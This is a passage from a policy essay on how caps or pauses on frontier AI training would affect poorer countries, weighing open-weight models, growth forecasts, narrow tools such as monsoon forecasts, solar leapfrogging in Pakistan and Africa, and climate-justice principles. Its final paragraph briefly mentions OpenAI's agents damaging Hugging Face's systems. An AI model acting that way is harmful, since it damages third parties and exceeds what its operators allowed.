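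India, like China, may be an exception. The Indian company Sarvam AI has trained models from scratch, as have the makers of Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and of InkubaLM, a model for African languages. They wanted models that worked better in local languages, and a cap at the frontier would still allow such projects. If Indian companies later tried to train much larger models, the cap would stop them, and the Indian government could then claim a real loss.

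### Why downloaded models would survive a cap

Training a frontier model takes a very large group of chips working together for weeks or months. Inspectors can look for the chips and the electricity they use, which makes a cap enforceable. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and running the model from that file takes far less equipment. A hospital that runs a small open-weight model on one server is well below Scher's threshold for reporting, and most proposals would permit this use.

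No supplier can withdraw such a file either. The World Bank's list of open models includes Apertus, DeepSeek, Falcon, Gemma, Kimi, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which come from companies and institutes in several countries. Developers in Latin America and Southeast Asia have already used open models to build regional ones, Latam-GPT and SEA-LION.

Even a full ban would be hard to enforce against these copies, because governments would have to search private computers all over the world. They could still forbid hospitals, schools and companies to use the models openly, but this would mostly stop law-abiding users such as clinics, while fraudsters could keep using the models.

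But a downloaded model does not improve by itself. Its knowledge goes out of date, somebody has to maintain the software around it, and the chips eventually wear out. The largest open models also need more hardware than a small clinic or university can buy. The supply of open models could shrink too. By the World Bank's count, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. A treaty might also stop companies from releasing the weights of models near the cap. How much a poorer country kept would depend on which models were open when the cap took effect, so any government that expects a cap has a good reason to store copies now.

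### What economists expect poorer countries to gain

The value of using AI, now or later, depends on how much it raises incomes. The World Bank is optimistic because poorer countries are short of doctors, agricultural advisers and capable officials, and AI can do some of their work. In Kenya, for example, the judiciary has used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries. It also estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in the poorer group at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in the richer one.

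These estimates cover what AI could do to existing jobs and do not measure growth. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or creating better jobs at scale is hard to find. It also expects a much smaller productivity gain in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones if AI use stays at current levels.

The International Monetary Fund's 4% figure for sub-Saharan Africa does measure growth. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that it is the total gain over ten years in a scenario with high adoption, or roughly 0.4% a year.

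Trade models give figures of a similar size. *AI meets trade*, an OECD paper, estimates in its central scenario that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, but they need to use it themselves to remain competitive. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers and Kalachyhin, 2025), a World Trade Organization working paper, estimates that AI could raise world output by an extra 13% over 15 years in its most optimistic scenario. Poorer economies could capture more of that gain with better digital infrastructure.

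These estimates give a rough cost for a slower advance in AI. If AI adds 0.4% to a region's income each year, starting a year late costs the region about 0.4% of its income for as long as it stays a year behind. On the IMF's scenario, a two-year delay would cost sub-Saharan Africa less than 1% of its income, even if pacing stopped every gain from AI in the meantime, which it would not. That is a real loss in a region with so many poor people, but it is far smaller than the phrase "a century of development in a decade" suggests.

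*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026), examines whether poorer countries would share in growth from AI. In a separate essay, Björkegren gives several reasons to expect a smaller gain there. Companies in rich countries are adding AI to the work of managers, technicians and professionals, who make up 41% of workers. In low- and middle-income countries the share is below 10%, so AI has fewer people to assist. Many markets, clinics and schools also keep few digital records, which makes it hard for an AI system to track what happens in them. Björkegren also thinks that even millions of data scientists working for small farmers would probably not achieve much, because most farms are short of things other than analysis.

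Björkegren also describes how this could reverse. If AI could do a whole job, such as devising a marketing plan or designing a product, a shopkeeper with little schooling could get help that used to require a team of professionals. Today's models still need a good deal of human guidance, so companies may not yet have built the AI that would help people with the least education, and a lasting cap would prevent them from building it.

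Some obstacles to development would remain whichever AI model a country could use. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* considers AI in light of older explanations of poverty, including tropical disease, poor soils and governments that serve a small elite. A better model might help breed a crop for poor soils, but it is hard to see how it would stop an elite from taking the proceeds.

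### Growth after AI and the ownership of machines

The conventional estimates would be much too low if AI and robots came to do most work. The Coefficient Giving model explores that case. Its author is Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker who also publishes as Rafael Proenca. He treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Machines (K) do a share *f* of the tasks and workers (L) do the rest, which gives total output of

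Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Today a factory that doubles its robots without hiring more people does not double its output, because some tasks still need people. As AI raises *f*, fewer such tasks remain, so extra machines add more output and growth speeds up.

Poorer countries follow the same path some years later because employers automate a task only when a machine is cheaper than a person. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run would save money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but lose money in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the model's technical note, shows that a steady fall in the cost of automation produces both accelerating growth and a fixed lag between rich and poor countries. The lag is the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to cancel the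 poorer country's disadvantage. If machines are ten times less worthwhile there and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years.

In the central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and end up growing by 18% a year, while poorer ones follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. Each year cut from the lag is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, or roughly $8,000 for each of the 5.4 billion people in those countries, whose average income is now $4,200 a year.

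In the model, a poorer country's income depends on when its own automation begins, whatever the cause of the delay. An AI pause that delayed automation everywhere by a year would therefore cost these countries about as much as an extra year of lag. Slower progress could also lengthen the lag. If restraint made machine costs halve every four years instead of three, the same tenfold disadvantage would take about thirteen years to overcome.

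The 18% figure is an assumption, and many economists think it is far too high for the near future. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. If AI added 2.5 percentage points a year to growth and reached a poorer country ten years late, that country's income would be about 22% lower than with no delay, compared with about 80% lower in the Coefficient Giving scenario. A one-year pause would lower its income by about 2.5%. The model also leaves out the chance of catastrophe, which is the reason for restraint. Latham-Proença himself suggests that helping poorer countries keep up may be the second most important task for human welfare, after preventing an AI catastrophe.

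Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that poorer countries would need to own the machines. Since the Second World War, the usual way out of poverty has been to sell goods made with cheap labour to richer countries. The exports paid for foreign equipment, and local companies learned what demanding customers wanted. If robots make the same goods in rich countries, low wages will stop being an advantage. Savings would also flow to the fast-growing economies, making borrowing more expensive everywhere else. Chatbots would not solve this, because a country like the Democratic Republic of Congo lacks roads, trucks, houses and medicines far more than it lacks legal advice. Most new income would go to whoever owns the machines, so Proenca wants companies in poorer countries to acquire as many as they can.

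*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an earlier theory paper, reached the same worrying result from very few assumptions. It assumes that robots substitute closely for workers and that rich and poor countries differ only in their overall productivity. In the model, better robots then widen the gap between those countries.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, agrees with Proenca about machines but sees some hope in the fact that a country can import self-driving tractors or warehouse robots quickly if it finds the money, while educating a workforce takes a generation. Tadepalli, a former development economist who now works on AI safety, also expects much of AI's benefit to come from products nobody thinks of as AI, such as seeds bred for African soils. He says his guesses are worth very little, and neither he nor Proenca has data from an economy that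 has been through this.

If Proenca and Tadepalli are right, to grow, a poorer country needs tractors, robots, electricity and affordable loans more than the right to train a frontier model. But someone still has to develop the AI that runs the machines, so a permanent cap could take away the route to growth they hope for.

The same cap would also delay the expected harm to poorer countries. Tadepalli thinks AI has already ended call centres and similar services as a path to growth, and that AI investment may raise interest rates enough to cause debt crises. A slower advance would give garment factories more years of exports and governments more time to reduce their debts. How these benefits compare with the losses from delay probably varies greatly between countries. Bangladesh, which depends on garment exports, is more at risk from fast automation than a country that exports copper.

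### Is access enough?

A treaty that forbids building frontier models seems to take only access from a country that could never have built one, and others can supply that access. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. The World Bank points out that the countries that gained most from steam power or electricity were not always the ones that invented them, which gives this view some support. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policies but can afford to adopt AI. A government that spent its health budget on a second-rate frontier laboratory would make its people poorer in order to exercise a right.

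Critics of this view answer that access on somebody else's terms is dependence, which extends even to which languages the model handles well. The World Bank shares part of this worry. It warns that developing countries could come to depend on technology they do not control, and that imported AI often works badly. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. *AI won’t be the next leapfrog miracle* reports worse failures. A tuberculosis detector that had passed its tests elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. In Uganda, a dermatology app whose developers reported accuracy of about 70% included the right diagnosis in its top five guesses for dark skin only 17% of the time.

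People also learn by building things. Björkegren describes Kenyan entrepreneurs who coped with unreliable internet connections by developing ways to run AI models on the device itself, which they would not have learned to do by subscribing to an American chatbot. Customers around the world now want the technique.

Both the failures and the Kenyan success support a claim to build and adapt models, but they provide little evidence about frontier models. The Ugandan app needed better pictures of Ugandan skin, which a larger training run in California would not have supplied. The Kenyan engineers learned from making models small. A cap on only the largest runs would leave almost all of this learning unaffected. It would interfere if the threshold were low, or if regulators kept lowering it as training became cheaper, so poorer countries have reason to care a great deal about where the threshold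 is and who can change it.

The dependence argument is stronger when it is about bargaining power. A buyer who could build an adequate substitute gets better terms than one who could not, even if the buyer never builds it. Open-weight models and competition between American and Chinese suppliers now give poorer countries some of that power. Restraint could weaken both sources of bargaining power if it stopped new open releases or left only a few licensed sellers. Access alone would then be worth less than it is today, and a promise of access would need to guarantee price and continued supply, as well as include the compensation that climate negotiators usually discuss.

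Being unable to build now is also different from being forbidden to build for good. South Korea could not have made advanced chips in 1960, and a treaty reserving the industry for existing producers would have looked harmless at the time. But if a ceiling binds everyone and stays fixed, companies elsewhere can reach it as chips become cheaper, which shrinks the leaders' advantage in capability. Mithun MK's complaint that a pause would freeze the hierarchy is therefore more convincing about ownership and compute than about the models' capabilities.

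### How an AI cap differs from an emissions cap

An emissions cap restricts what a country does itself. If India accepts one, its government has to stop Indian companies from building coal plants in India, and Indian households pay for the alternative. An AI cap mostly restricts a few foreign companies, although some of the work it prevents would have benefited Indians. The Indian government would have little to do beyond inspecting the country's larger data centres.

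People generally have a stronger claim against someone who stops them from using what is theirs than against someone who declines to make something new for them. If a Californian company decided on its own not to train its next model, few people would say it had wronged Malawi. A treaty goes further, because it forbids the sale even when the company wants to sell and Malawi wants to buy. Malawi would then have a grievance, but a weaker one than if the treaty had closed its only power station.

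An exemption from AI limits would do little for most poorer countries, because under those limits the better models their clinics might have used would never be built. These countries would benefit from a say in how strict the limits are, secure access to the permitted models, and a share of what those models earn.

Emissions cuts by rich countries helped poorer ones by slowing warming and by leaving them more room to emit. AI restraint by rich countries also reduces a danger to everyone, but it may reduce the flow of new medicines, seeds and machines to people who had no part in creating the danger. Even poorer countries that never sign an agreement therefore have an interest in how far American and Chinese companies restrain themselves.

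The comparison with emissions limits is closest for a ban that withdraws existing AI systems. Kenya's government would have to order hospitals and schools to stop using tools they already rely on, much as a strict emissions limit would force it to shut down working power plants. The comparison also fits India if the cap stops a model that an Indian company is ready to train. For most other countries, and under milder forms of restraint, the loss is missing out on a better product from abroad. How serious that loss is depends partly on whether narrow systems can do the same work.

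## Skipping fossil fuels, and whether narrow AI offers a similar path

When poorer countries say they need fossil fuels to develop, supporters of climate limits often reply that clean energy now lets those countries skip that stage. Economists call this leapfrogging, which means getting a service from a newer technology without first using the older one. Supporters of AI restraint can similarly argue that if narrow systems can forecast the rains, read X-rays and help find medicines, poorer countries might develop with those while governments hold back general AI.

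Leapfrogging works when the substitute gives people the same service, costs no more, and does not depend on the stage they skip. Mobile phones met these conditions in much of Africa, where most families never had a landline. A mobile phone carries a conversation as well as a landline does, and people can take it with them. One tower can serve a whole village for far less than running copper wire to every house, and neither caller needs a landline. But phones still needed electricity, and many companies had to run their towers on diesel generators where the grid was poor. And 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

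### The solar surge in Pakistan and Africa

Pakistan is the most striking recent example in energy. In *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy*, Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026) estimate that households, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in the two years to June 2025, bringing the total to 38 GW. The new panels alone match the capacity of all the country's working coal, gas and oil plants, although a panel in Pakistan generates on average only about a sixth of what it can produce in full sun. Even so, these small systems supplied 28% of Pakistan's electricity by 2025, up from 10% two years earlier.

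People bought the panels because they were cheap and grid power was expensive and unreliable. Electricity costs about 20 rupees per kilowatt-hour from a home system with a medium battery, about 40 from the grid, and about 120 from a diesel generator. Farmers switched fastest. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of irrigation wells running on solar power rose from almost nothing to 61%, while the diesel share fell from 79% to 28%. But cheap pumping may drain the groundwater.

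A satellite survey estimated Pakistan's solar capacity at 27.5 GW, and Chinese export records set an upper limit of 47 GW. Panel imports have continued since then, reaching a total of nearly 55 GW by March 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025*.

Africa started later and from a lower base. Down To Earth's *Africa’s solar boom is bigger than official statistics reveal* (2026) reports an estimate by Ember, an energy think tank, that Africans installed 12 GW of solar in 2025 and will install 17 GW in 2026. The International Energy Agency recorded about half as much for 2025, because most of the new panels are on private roofs and never enter official records. The growth is also widespread. TaiyangNews' *Africa Solar Installations Set To Hit Record 17 GW In 2026* (2026) notes that South Africa's share of the continent's solar imports fell from 52%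 in 2023 to 20% by June 2026.

Ember's figures are based on Chinese exports and assume that people eventually install about 73% of the panels, a share that is hard to check. *Africa's Solar Inflection Point* (Amoah and Bazilian, 2026) compares 58.1 GW of panels shipped to Africa since 2017 with only 23.4 GW known to be operating. Some of the remaining panels are probably on roofs but unrecorded, and others are probably in warehouses. Even if Ember is right, 17 GW is about 11 watts for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people, enough in full sun to power one LED bulb. About 563 million Africans still have no electricity, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa is still the solar king, but its crown is slipping* (2026).

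### Evenings, cement and steel

Solar panels best meet the conditions for leapfrogging when the power is for daytime uses, such as shops and irrigation pumps. In the evening, a Pakistani family without a battery has to buy electricity from the grid at full price, so it still depends on the system it was supposed to skip. Jones and colleagues calculate that round-the-clock solar power requires more spending on batteries than on panels. Pakistan imported 4.6 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, which could store about 3% of one day's solar output.

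Money could solve much of this. Large solar and battery sites in Saudi Arabia can now provide nearly continuous power at about $70 per megawatt-hour, which is competitive with gas. But a new factory also needs a connection to a working grid, which somebody has to build. The Energy for Growth Hub, an energy policy think tank, expects lower-income countries to only partly skip the older kind of grid.

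Heavy industry is harder to run without fossil fuels. Solar panels can run the motors in a Pakistani cement plant, but the kilns still burn conventional fuels to reach the temperatures they need, and the limestone releases carbon dioxide as it heats. Most steelmakers that start from iron ore use coal to heat the ore and remove its oxygen. Cleaner methods exist, but they usually cost more. Pakistan has no ore-based steel industry, so its solar boom is poor evidence about whether a country could build one without coal. A country can import its steel and cement, but that moves the coal burning abroad. African governments cite these difficulties when they ask for continued finance for gas.

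### Do later developers use less energy?

A country might also leapfrog by using less energy, whatever the source. Arthur van Benthem, a Wharton economist, once worked on long-term energy scenarios at Shell. He recalls in the Breakthrough Institute's *Leapfrog or Backfire?* that his team assumed efficient technology would let China grow on less energy than rich countries had needed. He later tested this assumption in *Energy Leapfrogging* (van Benthem, 2015), using data on 76 countries from 1960 to 2006.

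Van Benthem compared developing countries with industrialised ones when they had the same income, between $3,500 and $10,000 per person. In his first calculation, each 1% rise in income went with a 0.67% rise in energy use in the developing countries and a 0.24% rise in the industrialised ones. Other versions narrowed the gap, and the difference was statistically weak, but the developing countries did not need less energy in any of them.

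This is surprising, because refrigerators and cars had become more efficient. Van Benthem found suggestive evidence that people now buy more energy-using goods, such as cars, than people with the same income once did. Rich countries had also moved some of their factories to poorer ones, but this could not explain the whole result. A commentary, *Energy Leapfrogging or Not* (2015), points out that if people bought more of these goods because efficiency had made them cheaper, the rebound must have been very large.

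*Leap-frogging and energy consumption*, a later study with data up to 2016, found the opposite. In its sample, industrialising economies needed less extra energy for each increase in income than rich countries had needed decades before. The study covers 34 countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and includes many more recent energy prices for those 34. The evidence on efficiency is therefore divided, with the newer data more favourable to leapfrogging.

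Both studies measure how much energy countries use but not where it comes from. Pakistan's electricity use rose by 21% in two years, much faster than its economy grew, yet solar panels supplied all the increase. A country may need as much energy as Britain once did and still avoid burning much of the coal, which matters most for a limit on emissions.

### The case for tool AI

Some campaigners believe that AI, like energy, has a safer alternative. They want tool AI, meaning systems that people use for a chosen purpose and keep under control, in place of systems that do most human work on their own. In the Future of Life Institute's September statement, Aguirre writes that controllable tools could drive scientific discovery and cure diseases, but that companies are in a "race-to-replace". He would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it, and again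 before they release it. PauseAI's exemption for narrow systems comes from a similar hope.

A system can be controllable without being narrow. A general assistant that reliably obeyed its users might satisfy Aguirre. Narrow tools are usually easier to control because they can do so few things, but a narrow program for designing viruses could still be extremely dangerous.

The World Bank provides some support for the idea that narrow AI can help poor countries. It finds that the visible gains in public services have come largely from predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate things such as rainfall or the risk of disease. Amitabh Kant, former head of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, argues in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* that India should aim to use AI better than anyone else, not to build the biggest language model.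 But both are discussing what a country should build for itself. Neither proposes that it do without general models from abroad, which the World Bank wants countries to adapt.

### Forecasts, proteins and a farm chatbot

The monsoon forecasts that Indian farmers received in 2025 are probably the best example of narrow AI being used in a poorer country. If farmers sow after the first heavy rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die and they have to buy seed again. India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, with the probability that lasting rain would begin in their area in each of the coming weeks.

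*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts combine two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with the researchers' own statistical model, which uses 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. The statistical model reflects a farmer's expectation that if the rains are late, they are probably coming soon. In one region, the record of past dates gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%.

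When forecasting more than a week ahead, the AI models did not reliably beat this simple reasoning, so their forecasts alone could have misled farmers whose own expectations were more accurate. The combination did beat it, with an error about 15% lower than the statistical model's at one week and a small advantage remaining at four weeks. In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the forecasts predicted the dry period.

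The forecasts were still coarse. Each covered a square roughly 200 kilometres across, and in 7 of the 28 squares the rains began before any message went out. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped make the forecasts, estimates in Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* that the largest saving among farmers who used AI forecasts in Telangana, another Indian state, was $560.

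India had rain records and experts that many poorer countries lack. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how the university led the choice of models, working with researchers from Indian institutes. But Aitken and colleagues found that the combined forecast lost little accuracy when they gave it fewer years of rain data, so the method might work in East Africa. *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that the researchers are already working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. India's own weather service launched an AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

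Protein-structure prediction requires even less from the countries that use it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades and shared in a public archive, and researchers anywhere can look up its predictions for free. A biologist in Nairobi who studies a malaria protein can start with its likely shape instead of spending months measuring it. Turning that shape into a medicine still takes chemists, clinical trials and a lot of money.

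The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR, an AI service that advises farmers in the state of Maharashtra and looks like narrow AI but is not. Farmers ask about pests, prices or the weather by voice or text in a local dialect. The system translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as India's agriculture department, and sends back a short answer that names its source. People downloaded it more than 3 million times in a few months, which is evidence that they wanted advice, but not that their harvests improved.

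The World Bank calls MahaVISTAAR "small AI" because it is cheap and works on basic smartphones. But it uses generative AI, the same kind of technology as ChatGPT. A similar platform in Kerala maps crops from satellite images and diagnoses plant diseases from photographs, and the state is now adding a generative assistant. A small tool may therefore be built on a general model, and a ban on general AI could disable it.

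### Where narrow AI falls short

A narrow system can match or beat a general one at a well-defined job such as forecasting rain, but it is a poor substitute when nobody can predict what people will ask. A nurse might want to check a dose, fill in an insurance form, and explain the treatment in a patient's language. Three narrow tools could handle those tasks, but not an unrelated question that came next.

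Narrow tools are cheap to run but expensive to make, because each needs its own data and people who understand both the subject and machine learning. The World Bank finds that data quality and availability are the most common barriers to AI in government. A health ministry that wanted help with 50 tasks in 20 languages would need 1,000 tools if each handled one task in one language. A general model could attempt all 1,000 combinations after one training run that a foreign company had paid for, although the ministry would still have to check the answers.

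Many narrow tools also depend on general models, which engineers use to write code, translate examples and label data. These tasks are some of the slowest in building a narrow system. World Bank researchers used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to code and label data for the *World Development Report*. This help is most valuable in a country with few specialists.

Solar panels similarly depend on coal, since most come from China, which still burns it for about half of its electricity. Pakistan could skip coal partly because China used it. A country that skips a stage of development can rely on another that went through it, but under a worldwide ban on general AI, no country would have gone through that stage.

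Supporters of restraint can reply that few of them want such a ban. Under a cap on larger training runs, engineers in Nairobi could still use today's general models to build narrow tools, and the nurse could keep the assistant. Using an existing model adds almost no danger, so regulators would have little reason to take it away.

General models need local data too. A few languages dominate the text that companies train them on, so a ministry that wants good answers in a small language may have to collect recordings and hire specialists whether it uses a general model or a narrow one. Countries can also share some narrow tools to spread the cost, as they already do with weather models.

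Narrow tools may also become cheaper, as solar power did. Solar was far too expensive to replace coal in 1992, and it became affordable only after governments and manufacturers had spent decades developing it. The history of language software is less encouraging, because general models have largely replaced the separate programs companies used to build for translation, summaries and answering questions. One model did all these jobs well.

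| Task | Can narrow AI replace general AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting weather | Yes | Narrow models already do it well, and countries can share them |
| Predicting protein structures | Yes | Anyone can use the results, though medicines need much more |
| Reading X-rays or spotting crop disease | Yes, where local images exist | The job is well defined, but each setting needs its own tests |
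| Speech and translation in small languages | Partly | Adapting a general model is usually cheaper than starting again |
| Open-ended advice for nurses, farmers and pupils | No | The questions are too varied |
| Office work and software | No | The work combines too many kinds of task |

A "yes" in the table means that narrow AI can do the task, not that doing it will make people healthier or richer. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The evidence for general AI in clinics is no better, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer either kind.

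Narrow AI can do tasks that are important to sick people and farmers, and many of these would count as necessities in Shue's sense. But an economy that hopes to sell services abroad has more need of the tasks narrow AI cannot do, and the models of growth after AI assume machines that can take over most kinds of work. If a treaty withdrew general AI, a poor country could still have good weather forecasts and better tuberculosis screening, but it would have a strong case that narrow tools did not replace what it had lost.

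## Responsibility for past harm and the ability to pay

If AI restraint deprives poorer countries of something that narrow AI tools cannot replace, somebody has to bear that loss. Somebody also has to pay for the inspectors and tests that restraint requires. In climate politics, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) assigns most such burdens to rich countries. People defend this on the grounds that rich countries caused the harm, that they benefited from causing it, or that they can afford to pay. How well CBDR carries over to AI depends on which of these three justifications is used.

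### Principle 7 and the American statement

Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known wording of CBDR, bases states' common but differentiated responsibilities on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. The text therefore mentions causing harm and being able to pay, but not benefiting from that harm.

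The United States joined the consensus but added a written statement on Principle 7. It accepted that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their industrial development, wealth and technical expertise. It rejected any reading that implied American obligations or liabilities, or that reduced the responsibilities of developing countries. The United States thus agreed to lead because it had the means, without accepting a duty to pay for past harm. According to *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991), it had also refused to pay for "ecological reparations" in earlier talks on the ozone layer.

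### Who caused the warming

The argument that rich countries should pay for the harm they caused is older than the climate talks. *Need For Fairness In Climate Change Negotiations* (Mohanty, 2025) traces it to the early 1970s. At the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, said that many advanced economies had grown rich by dominating others and using the labour and resources of colonised countries.

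Shue's 1999 article *Global environment and international inequality* starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. Shue argues that if a party has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage.

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, counts carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1850. By 2023 the United States had emitted about 24% of the total, the European Union 17%, China 15%, and India between 3% and 4%. China now produces nearly a third of each year's emissions, so its share of the total is rising quickly. The ranking changes if the count includes forest clearing. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, included it in 2021 and found that the American share was 20% and that Brazil and Indonesia were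 among the five largest emitters.

The method of counting can matter even more. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research group, attributed 3.9% of the greenhouse gases building up in the air to India. Agarwal and Narain, two Indian environmentalists, used the same emissions data but first credited each country with a share of what oceans, plants and soils absorb, in proportion to its population. India's share of the buildup fell to 0.013%, and the American share rose from 17% to 27%. Agarwal and Narain proposed fining countries $25 for each excess tonne of carbon, which would have cost the United States $38.3 billion a year.

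Measurement alone therefore cannot show who owes what. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who cause pollution should cover its costs. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), the philosopher Simon Caney argues that applying this principle requires first deciding what a fair share of the atmosphere is, because otherwise nobody can tell who took more than that.

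### Who benefited, and who can afford it

Many people alive today still gain from the factories of the nineteenth century, though they did not run them. Shue compares a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born that year in Bangladesh. The Belgian child could expect better medical care, food and schooling, in large part because Belgium had industrialised. Under what Caney calls the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from past pollution should pay for its harm. He insists that this is not a version of polluter pays, because it can require payment from people who polluted nothing.

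The argument from ability to pay is simpler. Shue imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, in a world where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If everyone contributes a third, the richest still has $6,000, but the poorest has only $600 and can't survive. A flat rate seems fair only if we ignore what people have left after paying it. Shue concludes that when everyone has to contribute to a common project, those with the most should normally contribute the most.

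In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) reaches the same ability-to-pay principle by elimination. Some warming is nobody's fault, or at least not the fault of anyone alive. If the rich pay for it, they bear a burden they did not create, but so would the poor if they had to pay, and so would the victims if nobody paid. Since blameless people bear the burden in every case, it should go to those who can bear it most easily.

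The three grounds do not always apply to the same countries. Ukraine burned a lot of coal in Soviet times and is now fairly poor, so it owes much more as a polluter than it can easily pay. Singapore is rich but has a tiny share of past emissions.

### They did not know, and many are dead

Someone who built a coal-fired mill in 1850 could not have known what carbon dioxide would do to the climate. Shue replies that this ignorance is a reason not to punish the mill owner, for example with double damages, but that people often have to put right harm they did not foresee. Caney thinks this is too hard on people who had no way of knowing. He later proposed, as a compromise, that those who caused harm in ignorance should pay, but only as much as they gained from it.

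Ignorance also excuses a smaller share of cumulative emissions every year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide emissions to date have occurred since then.

The objection that many of the polluters are dead is harder to answer. Shue replies that their descendants benefited. Caney objects that industrialisation changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so without it today's Britons would never have been born. It is therefore false to say that living Britons are better off than they would have been without coal.

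One way around this is to treat the country as the debtor, since Britain would have existed either way. Caney objects that people would then be paying for decisions they never voted on, as if they had inherited their grandparents' debts. He prefers to combine two principles. Those who have emitted more than their fair share since 1990 should pay for the excess, and the most advantaged people should cover the remaining costs, including those of emissions by people who have died.

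### Posner and Weisbach's case against corrective justice

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty should not address past wrongs. They think corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer compensates a victim, does not suit climate change because many emitters are dead or were not careless by the standards of their time, and many of the victims are not yet born. If the United States had to pay compensation, the money would come from its taxpayers, including recent immigrants and people who emit very little. Posner and Weisbach agree that rich countries should help poor ones, but they consider a climate treaty a clumsy way to do it.

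They also think that states will join a treaty only if they expect to gain from it. A country with plenty of coal and little to fear from warming might therefore need to be paid before it would sign. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has compared this to extortion, because the victims could end up paying those who endanger them.

Shue responds to the proposal to deal with poverty separately by arguing that if rich states have no general duty to help poor ones, then poor states have no general duty to help with a problem that rich ones created, and they can set their own terms for cooperating. Posner and Weisbach are probably right that a treaty cannot work without the consent of the largest emitters. But this is a claim about what governments will accept, and it does not remove their obligations.

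### What the International Court of Justice said in 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but they carry considerable legal weight. The court held that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) should guide how states read the climate treaties, taking into account their past and present emissions and their different capabilities. It added that a country's status as developed or developing can change.

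The court also found that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate. Customary law applies whether or not a state has joined the treaties, as Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia (2026) emphasise in *Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out*. The duty therefore still applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. It may then have to pay compensation if the claimant can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The court did not say that any particular state owes money for its past emissions.

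The opinion is about the climate, but the duty not to let one's territory become a source of harm to other states is older than climate law. A government worried about a foreign AI laboratory could try to invoke that duty. It could probably demand precautions more easily than compensation, because the damage it feared would not have happened yet.

### Has anyone run up a debt by building AI?

The carbon dioxide from old power stations is already doing damage, but the AI catastrophe that people fear has not happened, so nobody owes compensation for it. Ordinary AI accidents do create debts. Hugging Face, for example, could ask OpenAI to pay for the damage OpenAI's agents did to its systems, but this would not give Malawi a claim.

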